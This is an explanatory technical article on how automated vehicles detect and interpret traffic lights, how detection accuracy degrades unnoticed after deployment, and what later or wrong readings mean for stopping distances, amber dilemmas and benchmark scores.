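# Monitoring traffic-light detection in deployed vehicles, and what follows when it degrades unnoticed

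## How a vehicle reads a traffic light, and how the reading can go wrong

Traffic-light recognition is how a car finds traffic lights in camera images, reads what they show and works out which ones it must obey. Some driver-assistance systems use it to warn the driver or to brake for a red light, and driverless taxis depend on it at every signalled junction. A light's signal state is what it shows at a given moment: red, amber, green, an arrow, flashing or dark. In most places only a camera can read it. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can locate a lamp housing but cannot detect the light's colour. Some junctions broadcast their state by radio, but *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights* (Polley, Polley and colleagues, 2025) notes that such equipment is still sparse.

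Vehicles now read traffic lights with a neural network. Engineers train it on images labelled with the correct answer, usually by a person, then measure its accuracy on other labelled images and release it. After release, the streets, weather and lamps keep changing and the camera ages, but nobody supplies the correct answers any more, so the detector can get worse without anyone noticing.

### From exposure to decision

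The survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides research on reading traffic lights into detection, state recognition and relevance estimation. A moving vehicle must also capture images with a camera before these steps, then smooth the results and make a driving decision. The ATLAS system, which two research institutes in Karlsruhe run in an adapted Audi, includes all these steps and is the present-day example here.

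Exposure is hard to set because a traffic light is small and bright. A long exposure can wash the lamp out to white, and a very short one can fall into the off phase of an LED lamp, which pulses faster than the eye can follow. The lens is also a compromise, because a car needs a narrow view to detect a light far down the road but a wide view when it waits at a European stop line, where the lights stand close by. The Karlsruhe car has three forward cameras, with horizontal views of 31, 61 and 106 degrees. One copy of the detector always runs on the middle camera. A second copy runs on the narrow camera and switches to the wide one within 10 metres of the junction.

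Detection means drawing a rectangle around each lamp housing in the image and giving it a confidence score between 0 and 1. Distant lights show very little detail. The Karlsruhe annotators began labelling each light when it was two to four pixels wide, which for the middle camera means about 130 metres away. Classification then assigns a state and a pictogram, such as a full circle or a left arrow. Older designs often cut out the rectangle and passed it to a second program for classification, whereas current detectors mostly do both jobs in one pass. Colour is easier to classify than the pictogram, so *TLD-READY* (Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system from the same group, has separate outputs for state and pictogram.

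The next step is to determine relevance, which is whether a detected light governs the vehicle's lane. ATLAS determines this with a prior map, a stored map of where traffic lights are and which movements they govern. The software extends a straight line from the camera through the centre of each rectangle and calculates how far the line passes from every mapped light within 180 metres. Small errors in calibration, positioning and mapping keep the lines from passing exactly through the lights, so the software chooses the one-to-one pairings with the smallest total distance and accepts only pairs less than two metres apart. Matching all the lights together works better than choosing the nearest light for each line. If the car's estimate of its own position is off to one side, the nearest mapped light may be the wrong one, but joint matching can still keep the lights in the correct order.

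A single frame can be wrong, so the system keeps the last nine readings of each light and takes a weighted vote:

score of a state = sum over its readings of confidence × (1 − age / 3 seconds) × m

Here m is 1 if the pictogram matches the map and 0.5 if it does not. The system selects the state with the highest score. When several lights govern the same movement, it applies the state of the light with the highest confidence to the whole group.

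Voting delays the recognition of a real change. With equal weights, a light that turns from green to red is still read as green until five red readings outnumber the four remaining green ones. *aUToLights* (Wu, Amenta and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system from the University of Toronto, gives the general rule for a simple majority over N frames: the old state persists for about N/2 frames after the change. Wu and colleagues instead used a hidden Markov model, a statistical filter that uses the probability of each state following another to discount sequences that real signals do not produce. Together with tracking from frame to frame, the filter raised the share of correct states in their own test images from 92.8 to 96.0 per cent, partly because it could carry a reading across frames in which something hid the light. Flashing lights remained difficult because a flashing lamp is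 dark for part of every cycle, and the software needs some of that cycle to tell flashing from off. Wu and colleagues attribute 195 wrong "off" readings to this delay.

In the last step, the planner, the program that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, looks up which group of lights governs the planned route. It stops for red (and, in ATLAS, for an unknown state) and goes on green. For amber, it calculates whether the vehicle can halt before the stop line, and drives through if the vehicle can't.

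### With a prior map and without one

Prior maps go back to the early years of driverless cars. Fairfield and Urmson's *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (2011) describes how Google mapped more than four thousand traffic lights and used the map on thousands of drives through intersections. The map recorded what each light controls and where it is, a position calculated from several images taken along the road. On later drives, the software projected that position into the camera image and searched an area three times the size of the light to allow for errors. If it found no readable lamp there, it assumed the light was amber.

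Such a map and the positioning equipment needed to use it are expensive. The alternative in those years was to search the whole image, but Barnes, Maddern and Posner (2015) noted in *Exploiting 3D Semantic Scene Priors for Online Traffic Light Interpretation* that this raises the chance of false detections. Better neural networks have reduced that problem. ATLAS searches the whole image first and then uses the map, mainly to determine which lights apply to the vehicle.

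A map also goes out of date. If a city installs a new light, a system that searches only where the map places a light will not look there. ATLAS may well detect the new light, but the map has no light within two metres to match it to, so according to the published description the detection has no influence on the decision. If the city removes a light, the map still shows one, and a system that treats an unknown state as red may stop unnecessarily. Wu and colleagues had used a map-first design and gave it up because of such errors. Their newer design discards a mapped light that has no detections. When a detected light is not on the map and two consecutive frames agree, the software estimates its position from the size of the rectangle and the standard size of a lamp housing. The map would also have recorded which lane the light governs, and the estimated position alone does not provide that.

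A map's coverage can also be narrow. In *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars*, Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues (2019) mapped only the lights that mattered for a particular route through the Brazilian city of Vitória, so a car that turns off that route needs another map.

Systems without a map have to work out from the image which lights apply to the car. The crudest rule is to pick the largest and topmost light, but *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) reports that this often fails at complex intersections. TLD-READY detects the arrows painted on the road, estimates from their position and size which ones are in the vehicle's own lane, and matches them to the arrows on the lights. Close to the stop line, where the car itself or other traffic hides the paint, it uses arrows from earlier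 frames. This worked well on a public dataset but poorly on its developers' own test drives. The newest approach, described in *One Perception, All Maneuvers* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), skips the matching. A network trained at Zhejiang University and the carmaker BYD outputs "go" or "stop" for each of four manoeuvres (straight on, left, right and U-turn) from one front-view image.

An outdated map entry cannot mislead a system that works without a map, and a newly installed light is the same to it as any other. But the system has no record of where lights should be. When software with a map fails to detect the only red light at a junction, the map still records that a light stands there, so the software can report an unknown state and the car can slow down. Without a map, a junction with an undetected light can look the same as a junction with no lights. The benchmark of Zou and colleagues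 labels a manoeuvre "go" when it has no signal of its own. This label is sensible for a right turn that no light controls, but it is a dangerous output when a light exists and the network has missed it.

### Missed red, false green, wrong relevance

A missed red is a red light that the system does not detect. On one of the Vitória test drives, a truck passed in front of a red light and the output changed to "off", the label for a mapped light that the system could not read. The car would have slowed down, because the designers treated "off" like red.

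A false green occurs when the system reads a light as green but the light is not green. Possatti and colleagues also observed this error, briefly and at long distance, on a longer drive along the same avenue. They consider it far worse than reading green as red, because it can send a car into a busy intersection, whereas reading green as red causes a needless stop. Needless stops also carry some risk, since hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

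A wrong-relevance error occurs when a vehicle reads a light correctly but follows it when it applies to a different lane. At some junctions on the avenue in Vitória, the two leftmost lanes turn left and three others go straight on. Each set of lanes has its own signals, and the camera usually has all of them in view. A car in a left-turn lane may therefore identify the green light for straight-on traffic correctly and wrongly follow it. A test that scores only rectangles and colours will count that frame as a success.

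Zou and colleagues combine the dangerous outcomes of all three errors in a false-go rate, the share of forbidden manoeuvres that the system marks as permitted. Their false-stop rate is the share of permitted manoeuvres that it marks as forbidden. Their own model had a false-go rate of 13.7 per cent and a false-stop rate of 4.2 per cent, and 93.6 per cent of all its go-or-stop answers were correct. Accuracy looks much better than the false-go rate because "stop" was the right answer in only about 24 per cent of cases, a share calculated from the three published figures. These rates are for single images without smoothing, so they don't measure how often a car would run a red light. Neither rate is meaningful without the other. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a general-purpose model in the same comparison, had a false-go rate of only 1.3 per cent because it answered "stop" so often, including in 49 per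 cent of the cases where the manoeuvre was permitted.

### The measures and their blind spots

Precision is the share of detections that are right, and recall is the share of real lights that the system detects. Raising the confidence threshold tends to increase precision and reduce recall. When Possatti and colleagues raised theirs from 0.2 to 0.5, precision on their local images rose from 60.9 to 69.5 per cent and recall fell from 62.3 to 57.2 per cent. They preferred the lower threshold because the map would filter out most of the extra false detections.

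Mean average precision (mAP) combines precision and recall in a single score. For each class of light, the evaluator plots precision against recall as the threshold moves and takes the area under the curve. The mAP is the average of these areas over all classes. It does not depend on the threshold in use, and in the Vitória test it was 55.2 per cent at both settings. Raising the threshold in a software update therefore changes how many red lights the vehicle misses but not the mAP. The score also gives a rare arrow the same weight as a plain red light, and it does not account for relevance or time.

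Latency is the time from the camera's exposure to a usable result. In ATLAS, it averages 184 milliseconds for a change of state, including smoothing. An average can hide slow cases, so engineers also refer to tail latency, which is the latency of the slowest frames, such as the slowest one in a thousand.

Most published detection figures count frames or single lights, but the driving risk arises once per signal approach, meaning one vehicle's drive up to one traffic light. A car that covers the last 120 metres at a steady 50 km/h takes about 8.6 seconds, which at 20 frames per second gives about 173 frames. If the system reads the light correctly until the final second and then reports a red light as green, it fails the approach despite reading 88 per cent of the frames correctly.

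A slice is a subset of cases that the evaluator reports separately, such as approaches into low sun or in rain. Weakness in a small slice barely changes the overall figure, and weakness in rain does not change it at all if the test data contain no rain. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the equipment or the software that changes how well a model performs. The published traffic-light tests do not quite measure drift. The TLD-READY detector's mAP of 0.28 on images from a new camera and city shows how much a change of conditions can reduce performance, but the test compares two settings and does not follow one vehicle over time.

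All of these measures except latency need labels, and a car in service produces images without them. The fleet's owner can pay people to label a sample afterwards. The vehicle cannot calculate its own recall, since that would require a count of the lights it failed to detect.

### Who is there to catch the mistake

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the usual scale of driving automation. *Self-Driving Cars* (Badue, Guidolini and colleagues, 2019) summarises it as running from level 0, where a system gives warnings and may intervene for a moment, to level 5, where a car needs no human in any circumstances. For traffic lights, the important differences are between the middle levels. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must supervise throughout and remains the driver. At level 3 the system drives under certain conditions, and the person must take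 over on request. At level 4, which includes today's driverless taxis, the car drives itself within a set area or set conditions and must reach a safe state without help from anyone on board.

With driver assistance, the safeguard against a false green is a driver who can see the same light. This works only if the driver is looking, and long stretches of faultless driving give little reason to look. Relying on the driver also tends to hide errors. If the driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, the false green goes unrecorded unless the car logs the intervention and somebody works out its cause.

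A driverless car has to rely on equipment and rules to guard against misread lights: several cameras, several lights for the same movement, a map that records where a light should be, and a cautious default when the light's state is unknown. These measures protect fairly well against a missed red, because the software can detect a gap in the readings. They work less well against a confident false green, because the software's reading looks the same as it would for a real green light.

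### Silent degradation

Silent degradation is a drop in a system's accuracy or speed, compared with its earlier performance, that triggers no alarm and doesn't show in any figure that anyone watches.

Many failures at red lights have causes other than degradation of the detector. Some detectors are weak in a certain condition from the start. The TLD-READY detector, for example, could not read a combined straight-and-right arrow because its training images contained none. A thorough test before release can find such a weakness, whereas finding degradation requires comparing the detector's performance on two dates. In other cases, which retraining the detector would not fix, the vehicle reads the light correctly but drives on. The planner may assume that the road is dry and overestimate how late the car can brake, or it may decide that the car cannot stop for an amber light and enter the junction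 on red.

The line between a constant weakness and drift is not always sharp. If an operator extends its service to a rainier city, a detector that has always been weak in rain will make more errors per thousand approaches, even though it has not changed. For the fleet this is drift, and anyone who checks only the detector's score on the old test images will not see it.

Detection can degrade for several reasons. Dirt or haze on the lens softens the image, and a knock that turns the camera by one degree shifts its line of sight by about 2.1 metres at a distance of 120 metres, which exceeds the two-metre tolerance in ATLAS. Leaves can grow across a light, or the sun can sit low behind it in another season. Cities replace signal equipment with new LED lamps or with arrows that the training images did not contain. Road works move a light or reassign a lane while the map keeps the old entry.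 A software update can raise the average score and still cause a regression, where the new version fails on a case that the earlier one handled. When other programs load the vehicle's computer more heavily, frames arrive late or get lost; Wu and colleagues traced some of their missed lights to dropped messages between programs.

Smoothing and redundancy make the system safer, but they also make such a loss harder to notice. In a vote over nine readings, the correct ones outvote a few bad ones, and the system can rely on a clearly visible light when its neighbour is dirty or half hidden. The final state can therefore stay correct while the share of wrong detections grows. Before the final state goes wrong, the car starts to get its first correct reading closer to the light. On one stretch in Vitória, that reading came 94 metres before the light with the lower confidence threshold and 61 metres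 before it with the higher one. A log that records only whether the car had the right state at the stop line would not show this difference.

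## Calculation: what a later or wrong reading does at a red light

To stop at the line, a car must first read the red light correctly from far enough away. That minimum distance depends on the car's speed, the delay before it brakes and how hard it brakes. School physics gives the distance for a flat road and steady braking, and even this simple case shows why a detector can get worse for a long time without causing an incident.

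### Stopping distance

A car that has to stop first travels at full speed while the camera exposes an image, the software processes it and the brakes respond. At speed v and with a total delay t, it covers v × t metres. Then the brakes slow it at a steady rate a. It comes to rest after v/a seconds, and its average speed over that time is v/2, so braking takes v²/(2a) metres. Adding the two parts gives:

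stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 13.9 metres per second. With a deceleration of 3 m/s², which is firm but comfortable, braking takes 32.2 metres. Every 100 milliseconds of delay adds 1.39 metres. The ATLAS system's average delay of 184 milliseconds adds 2.6 metres, for a total of 34.7 metres, not counting any delay in the brakes themselves.

The distance travelled during the delay grows in proportion to speed, and the braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 km/h, braking takes 11.6 metres and a delay of 100 milliseconds adds 0.83 metres. At 70 km/h, the figures are 63.0 and 1.94 metres. *Indy Autonomous Challenge* (2022) gives an extreme example from driverless racing, where a processing time of 200 milliseconds at 300 km/h adds about 17 metres to the distance at which the car must detect an obstacle. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of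 Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses the same two parts for a car approaching a stop sign, and counts the time detection and classification take as the car's reaction time. Its formula includes road friction, so bad weather lengthens the stopping distance even if the software is no slower.

### A reading that comes 200 milliseconds late

To stop at the line from 50 km/h while braking at 3 m/s², a car's brakes must take hold at least 32.2 metres before it. If the reading of the light comes 200 milliseconds late, the brakes take hold 2.8 metres closer to the line.

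With unchanged braking, the car stops 2.8 metres past the line. It crosses the line at √(2 × a × distance lost), which is 4.1 metres per second, or about 15 km/h. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) reports that German guidelines place the stop line 1.0 to 2.5 metres before the signal post. The front of the car would therefore end up beyond the post and possibly over a pedestrian crossing.

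If the planner instead recalculates the braking from the remaining distance, the car must brake at 3.28 m/s² to stop at the line. This is about 9 per cent harder than before, which a passenger would hardly notice. The same late reading therefore either causes a red-light violation or has no visible effect, depending on how the car brakes.

| Extra delay | Distance lost | Speed at the line with unchanged braking | Deceleration that still stops the car at the line |
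|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 1.4 m | 10 km/h | 3.14 m/s² |
| 200 ms | 2.8 m | 15 km/h | 3.28 m/s² |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m | 23 km/h | 3.83 m/s² |
| 1 second | 13.9 m | 33 km/h | 5.28 m/s² |

On a dry road, where the tyres can deliver roughly 7 m/s², braking harder can make up for an extra delay of at most 1.3 seconds. On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s², it can make up for just under 0.6 seconds.

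### Margin

Margin here means the distance at which the car gets its first dependable reading, minus the stopping distance. In the Vitória tests by Possatti and colleagues, with the higher confidence threshold, the latest first reading on the shorter drives came 59 metres before the light. A car at 50 km/h needs 32 metres to brake, which leaves a margin of 27 metres, or 1.9 seconds. The detector could lose 20 metres of range and the car would still stop in the same place with the same braking. At 70 km/h there is no margin, because braking takes 63 metres, and the car would have to brake harder, at 3.2 m/s², to stop in time.

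As detection degrades, the car first loses this margin, then brakes slightly harder, and finally crosses the line on red. Only the last stage produces an incident to count. Most approaches to a light don't test the margin, because the light is green or a queue has already slowed the car. A fleet with no recorded violations may therefore have plenty of margin or almost none.

In safety-argument templates written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give a sample requirement that the system must detect every red light from further away than the vehicle's stopping distance. This is the right comparison, but it gives only a pass or a fail. A system passes whether it has 50 metres to spare or one, so an engineer would have to track the detection distance over time to notice the margin shrinking.

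The choice of detection distance also matters in this comparison. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) requires the longest stop to fit within the maximum distance at which a system is guaranteed to detect an obstacle. A vehicle cannot measure the distance to an obstacle it has not detected, so its designers must assume there is one just out of range. Computing time shortens the usable distance further. In Vitória, with the higher threshold, the first correct reading came at about 84 metres on average and 59 metres at worst. The 59 metres comes from only five approaches, so it is far from a guarantee.

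Range depends on how many pixels a lamp covers:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × lamp width / distance

The Vitória camera spreads 1,280 pixels over 66 degrees, which gives a focal length of about 985 pixels. A lamp 30 centimetres wide is then 7.4 pixels wide at 40 metres and 3.7 at 80 metres. The network's input images are only 608 pixels wide, which reduces the lamp to 3.5 pixels at 40 metres and 1.8 at 80 metres. Possatti and colleagues concluded that their detector handled small lights badly and suggested a higher resolution.

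The formula also allows a rough comparison between a blurred image and a slow computer. Suppose a detector needs a lamp to be three pixels wide in the full image, and haze on the lens raises this to four. Its range falls from 99 to 74 metres, although real detectors have no such sharp cut-off. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers the lost 25 metres in 1.8 seconds, so a small loss of sharpness can shorten the available distance far more than a computer delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds.

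### The amber dilemma

So far the light has been red throughout the approach. If it instead changes from green to amber as the car approaches, the car must either stop or drive on, and a late reading can leave it too little time to do either.

Aniculaesei and Elhajji define two distances from the stop line. X_C is the shortest distance in which the vehicle can stop safely, including the delay. X_0 is the longest distance from which it can still get through before the amber ends. If X_0 is larger than X_C, a car between the two can do either and is in the option zone. If X_C is larger, a car between them can neither stop comfortably nor get through in time, and is in the dilemma zone, which has length X_C − X_0.

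Traffic engineers know that badly timed signals can cause the same problem for human drivers. An exercise in the University of Idaho's *Signal Timing Design* describes a driver who is too close to stop, drives on and sees the light turn red before reaching the line.

For a car that only has to pass the stop line before red, X_0 is its speed times the length of the amber. With three seconds of amber at 50 km/h, that is 41.7 metres. With the 184-millisecond delay, X_C is 34.7 metres, which leaves an option zone of 7 metres. Setting the two distances equal gives the longest delay that avoids a dilemma zone:

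longest delay = length of amber − v / (2a)

In this example it is 0.69 seconds. At 70 km/h, a three-second amber would be too short even for software with no delay, so faster roads need longer ambers. If "through" means that the car must clear a 15-metre-wide junction before red, then at 50 km/h X_0 shrinks to 26.7 metres and an 8-metre dilemma zone appears.

Late detection also delays the software's estimate of when the light will turn red, if the software starts timing the amber when it first detects it. If detection is 300 milliseconds late, the estimate is 300 milliseconds late too, and a car that drives on because of it can cross the line up to 300 milliseconds into red.

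To guard against wrong choices, Aniculaesei and Elhajji built a runtime monitor, a program that checks the driving software's decisions while the vehicle drives. They derived three rules from the Vienna Convention, the treaty behind most European traffic law, and wrote them in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold at each moment and the next:

- If the light is red or amber and the car reaches X_C, it must begin to brake progressively.
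- If the light changes from green to amber while the car is between X_0 and X_C, it must make an emergency stop.
- If the light changes from green to amber when the car is at X_0 or closer, it may drive on.

The monitor measures the distance by combining lidar with the camera image, compares it with X_C and X_0, and switches the car to another driving mode if a rule requires it.

An emergency stop may be harsher than necessary. With a total delay of one second and a three-second amber at 50 km/h, the dilemma zone is 4.4 metres long. Even a car at the edge nearest the line could stop at the line by braking at 3.5 m/s². A graded response would therefore often be enough, and any driver behind could react to it more easily.

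Aniculaesei and Elhajji tested the monitor only in AirSim, a driving simulator. They ran 100 approaches to a red light at target speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h, and the car broke no rule. The response started 40 to 65 milliseconds after the light was detected. This excludes detection time, so it is not comparable with the delay of a whole system. All the roads were straight, and the simulator could not provide the planned rain and fog. Because the tests were approaches to a red light, they are better evidence for the first rule than for the dilemma-zone rule.

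In a second test they placed lights at 27 distances between 1 and 85 metres and ran each case once. The system found every relevant light up to 76 metres away and none beyond. A car at 70 km/h that started braking at 76 metres, with no delay, would stop 13 metres before the light if it braked at 3 m/s². At short range the system confused lights for other lanes and directions with the relevant one, and below 10 metres it wrongly accepted three or four of them.

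Aniculaesei and Elhajji state that they assume the system reliably detects the change from green to amber, which is the most important limitation when a detector degrades. If the detector keeps reading green, neither braking rule applies and the monitor lets the car continue. The monitor can catch a bad decision based on a correct reading, but it has no independent way to check the reading itself.

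### Why more frames do not multiply the protection

A car gets many images of the same light, but they are not necessarily independent chances to detect it. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023), which models how a vehicle detects people, sets the probability of detection in one frame equal to the algorithm's recall. In the model, the processing time determines how many frames the vehicle gets before a collision. If the frames were independent, a detector that misses a red light in 10 per cent of frames would miss it five times in a row once in 100,000 cases. It would miss it ten times in a row, or for half a second at 20 frames per second, once in ten billion cases.

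Frames recorded during one approach to a light are not independent, because they share causes of error. For example, the sun may be behind the light in every frame, the same dirt may be on the lens, or the light may show an arrow that was missing from the training images. Frames 50 milliseconds apart are also nearly identical.

Suppose that a detector misreads red in 1 per cent of frames on ordinary approaches, but in 95 per cent of frames when the sun is low behind the light, which happens on one approach in a hundred. Averaged over all frames, the detector is wrong 1.9 per cent of the time. If errors at this rate were independent, a simple majority vote over nine frames would go wrong about once in three million votes. But the vote, which removes scattered errors very well, does almost nothing against glare, so it goes wrong on practically every low-sun approach, or about one approach in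 a hundred.

The Vitória results show this kind of clustering. With the lower confidence threshold, the software reported the light as unreadable in 63 of 359 red frames on one drive and in none of 468 on another. Over five drives, it read red as green in 13 frames, 12 of them from a single drive. Five drives is a small sample, but independent errors would be unlikely to cluster this much.

Bloomfield and colleagues found a similar pattern in MOT16, a public benchmark for following pedestrians through video. The best system they list had a recall of 75.6 per cent, so it missed about 24 per cent of the pedestrians in individual frames. It also followed 21.9 per cent of the pedestrians for less than a fifth of the time they were visible. If misses were independent, a person visible for 20 frames would have a chance of roughly two in a hundred million of being followed for so little of that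 time. The errors were concentrated on the same people frame after frame, and Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that this casts doubt on claims that using several images improves performance. That doubt also applies to traffic-light detection, although the figures don't, because pedestrians in a crowd hide one another more often than traffic lights do.

The benefit of extra cameras also depends on their failures being independent, and two cameras facing the same low sun would not fail independently. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that five sensors, each with a precision and recall of 0.9, would reach 0.991 by majority vote if they failed independently. They ask for evidence of that independence and name rain and gaps in the training data as possible causes of shared failures.

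### The unequal costs of the two errors

Since some approaches will go wrong from start to finish, the car needs a rule for what to do when it cannot read a light. Let p be the probability that the light is green, R the cost of running a red light and S the cost of a needless stop. Driving on has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R, and stopping has an expected cost of p × S. Driving on is the better choice only if

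p > R / (R + S)

If running a red light is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, the car should go only when it is more than 99.9 per cent sure of green. When it has not read the light, it is far less sure than that, so it should treat the light as red.

The Vitória car, called IARA, slows down, to a complete stop if necessary, when the output for a mapped light within 100 metres is "off". Possatti and colleagues also chose caution for amber. They had too few amber images to train a separate class, so they merged amber with red and accepted that the car would sometimes stop when it could have driven on. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise suggest that a vehicle which knows where to expect lights could respond to a missing one by assuming it is red or by limiting its speed.

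Under this rule, a missed red causes a delay instead of a danger, as long as the map is right and the car applies the rule before the last braking point. The rule also makes a loss of detection range visible, because the car brakes briefly before green lights. If it first reads a green light only 25 metres before the line, a car travelling at 50 km/h will have slowed to about 44 km/h before it speeds up again. This braking would be a useful warning if it were monitored.

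Not all software follows the rule. According to *Traffic Light*, part of the documentation for the open-source driving system Autoware, the car stops if its reading of a mapped light has expired, but treats the light as permission to pass if it has never found the light's signal. Passing in the second case avoids stops at lights that exist only on an old map, but it is dangerous when glare hides a real light for the whole approach. To keep its output from flickering, Autoware also ignores a stop signal until it has lasted a set time, which adds to the delay.

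No such default helps against a false green, because the software does have a reading. A high threshold for p does not help much either, since a network's confidence score is not a true probability and can be high when the answer is wrong. A second source that disagrees, such as another light for the same movement, can help, but the result depends on how the software resolves the conflict. Autoware, like ATLAS, uses the light with the highest confidence, so a false green overrides a correct red that has a lower score. A rule that stops the car if either light is red would be safer but would cause more needless stops.

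Those stops carry their own risks. Aniculaesei and Elhajji note that automated vehicles are often overcautious in difficult manoeuvres such as left turns across traffic, and that the resulting delays raise the risk of rear-end and sideswipe collisions. Suppose a driver follows one second behind at 50 km/h and needs 1.5 seconds to react. By the stopping formula, if the car in front brakes at 3 m/s², the follower must brake at 3.8 m/s² to avoid a collision. If the car in front makes an emergency stop at 7 m/s², the follower would need 14 m/s², which ordinary tyres cannot deliver. A car that treats an unread light as red should therefore start braking early and gently.

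Stopping out of caution can also block junctions when many lights become unreadable at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), automated vehicles are generally programmed to stop when their software is uncertain.

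Waymo's cars treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and then take turns. This is less strict than treating the signal as a permanent red, but the cars sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. The company does not say how many cars had to wait. The procedure had worked in smaller outages, when few cars needed help at the same time. A power cut can affect a whole fleet at once, as glare can affect many frames of one approach. Waymo paused its service and then began giving its cars information about regional outages so they would cross dark junctions more decisively.

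## Dataset and road tests: where accuracy falls

The distance at which a car first reads a light depends on how well its detector works in the conditions of that drive. To test this, researchers train a detector on one set of labelled images and score it on images from other streets or cameras, or with different weather or lamps. Scores often drop sharply, but a large drop does not always mean the detector misses more red lights.

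### How a benchmark counts a detection

A benchmark counts a detection as correct if its class is right and its rectangle overlaps the labelled one enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two rectangles share divided by the area they cover together. The mAP50 score requires an IoU of at least 0.5. The stricter mAP50-95 averages the results for ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

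The stricter score, mAP50-95, heavily penalizes small position errors when the lights are small. Most labels in the ATLAS dataset are four pixels wide. If a detector draws a rectangle of the right size one pixel too far to the left, it shares three of five pixel columns with the label, which is an IoU of 0.6. The detection passes at 0.5 but fails at most of the other thresholds, although the car would brake in the same way. A fall in mAP50-95 can therefore come from slightly misplaced rectangles rather than missed lights.

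### New streets and new cameras

For TLD-READY, Polley and colleagues trained several general-purpose object detectors separately on each of four datasets. On two, the Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset and the Californian LISA dataset, most models reached an mAP50 of up to 0.95 on validation images split off from the training data. On the separate test images, none scored above 0.65. The validation images probably showed many of the same streets as the training images, so they were a poor guide to performance on new streets.

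This gap is especially wide on the Bosch dataset because, as *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out, its training and test images come from different places and differ in how many lights they show. The same survey found unlabelled lights in public data, and lights whose labelled class changes from one frame to the next. These labelling errors lower a detector's score even when it is right. A test can also be too easy. YOLOv8 scored 0.99 on HDTLR, a private dataset from Karlsruhe. Polley and colleagues attribute this score partly to test images in which the lights are close to the car and therefore large.

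The Karlsruhe group built the ATLAS dataset to fill gaps in the public data. It has 33,044 images with 72,998 labelled lights, in 25 combinations of state and pictogram. The group's earlier detectors had performed much worse in rain, and the two largest datasets it had used, DriveU and LISA, contained no rainy images. The detectors had also done badly on wide-angle images, where the camera looks steeply up at lights above the street. ATLAS includes 2,776 images in medium to heavy rain and 2,777 from the wide-angle camera. Polley and colleagues don't report separate scores for either set of images, so they don't show how much accuracy fell in rain or how much of that loss the new images recovered.

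Four YOLO detectors were trained on DriveU alone, then on DriveU and ATLAS together. The table gives the mAP50 on test images from each dataset.

| Detector | Trained on DriveU, tested on DriveU | Trained on DriveU, tested on ATLAS | Trained on both, tested on DriveU | Trained on both, tested on ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| YOLOv9e | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
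| YOLOv10x | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| YOLO11x | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The choice of detector matters much less than the training images. After training on both datasets, the four detectors score within 0.02 of one another on ATLAS, whereas adding the ATLAS images raised each score by 0.17 to 0.22. The added images also made YOLOv8x and YOLOv9e slightly worse on DriveU. An engineer who tested such an update only on the new test images would see a large improvement and miss the loss on the old ones.

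Scores may fall from DriveU to ATLAS because ATLAS includes arrow classes the detectors were not trained on, rather than because they read ordinary lights less well in new places. DriveU has 20 classes in the form used for TLD-READY, and ATLAS has 25. A detector scores zero on any class missing from its training images. If it kept a score of 0.64 on 20 shared classes and scored zero on five new ones, its average would be 0.51. YOLO11x scored 0.53 on ATLAS, so the missing arrows alone could account for a loss of this size. Testing this would require the scores for each class.

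When the camera, the streets and the set of classes all change at once, it is hard to tell which change lowered accuracy. For traffic signs, *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a more careful design. It tests each region with a model trained without that region's dataset or any images of the region from other datasets.

### From the dataset to the road

In TLD-READY, Polley and colleagues tested a detector trained on DriveU in their car on ten drives through Karlsruhe. On 9,600 images they labelled from these drives, the detector had the mAP of 0.28 mentioned earlier, yet they also report that it almost always got the colour right during the drives. Both can be true because mAP gives every combination of colour and arrow the same weight. The detector confused distant arrows, could not recognise some combined ones, and often reported lights where there were none. These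 errors can greatly lower the average even if the detector still reads plain red and green lights correctly.

Further training on 9,000 of the new images raised the mAP to 0.959. The 600 test images came from a separate drive in a different season, so the change of season had little effect on accuracy when the car, camera and city stayed the same. One drive is weak evidence, but it suggests that unfamiliar equipment and arrows had been the larger problem.

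Relevance estimation lost more accuracy on the road than colour recognition did. On DriveU, the program that identifies the painted arrows in the car's own lane was 96 per cent accurate, excluding errors in detecting the traffic lights or matching them to the arrows. In Karlsruhe, the car still detected the painted arrows well, but the program often failed to identify the relevant ones. It relies on each arrow's position and size in the image, and a different camera changes both. A replaced or displaced camera could therefore make a working system misjudge relevance, and the detector's own score might not change.

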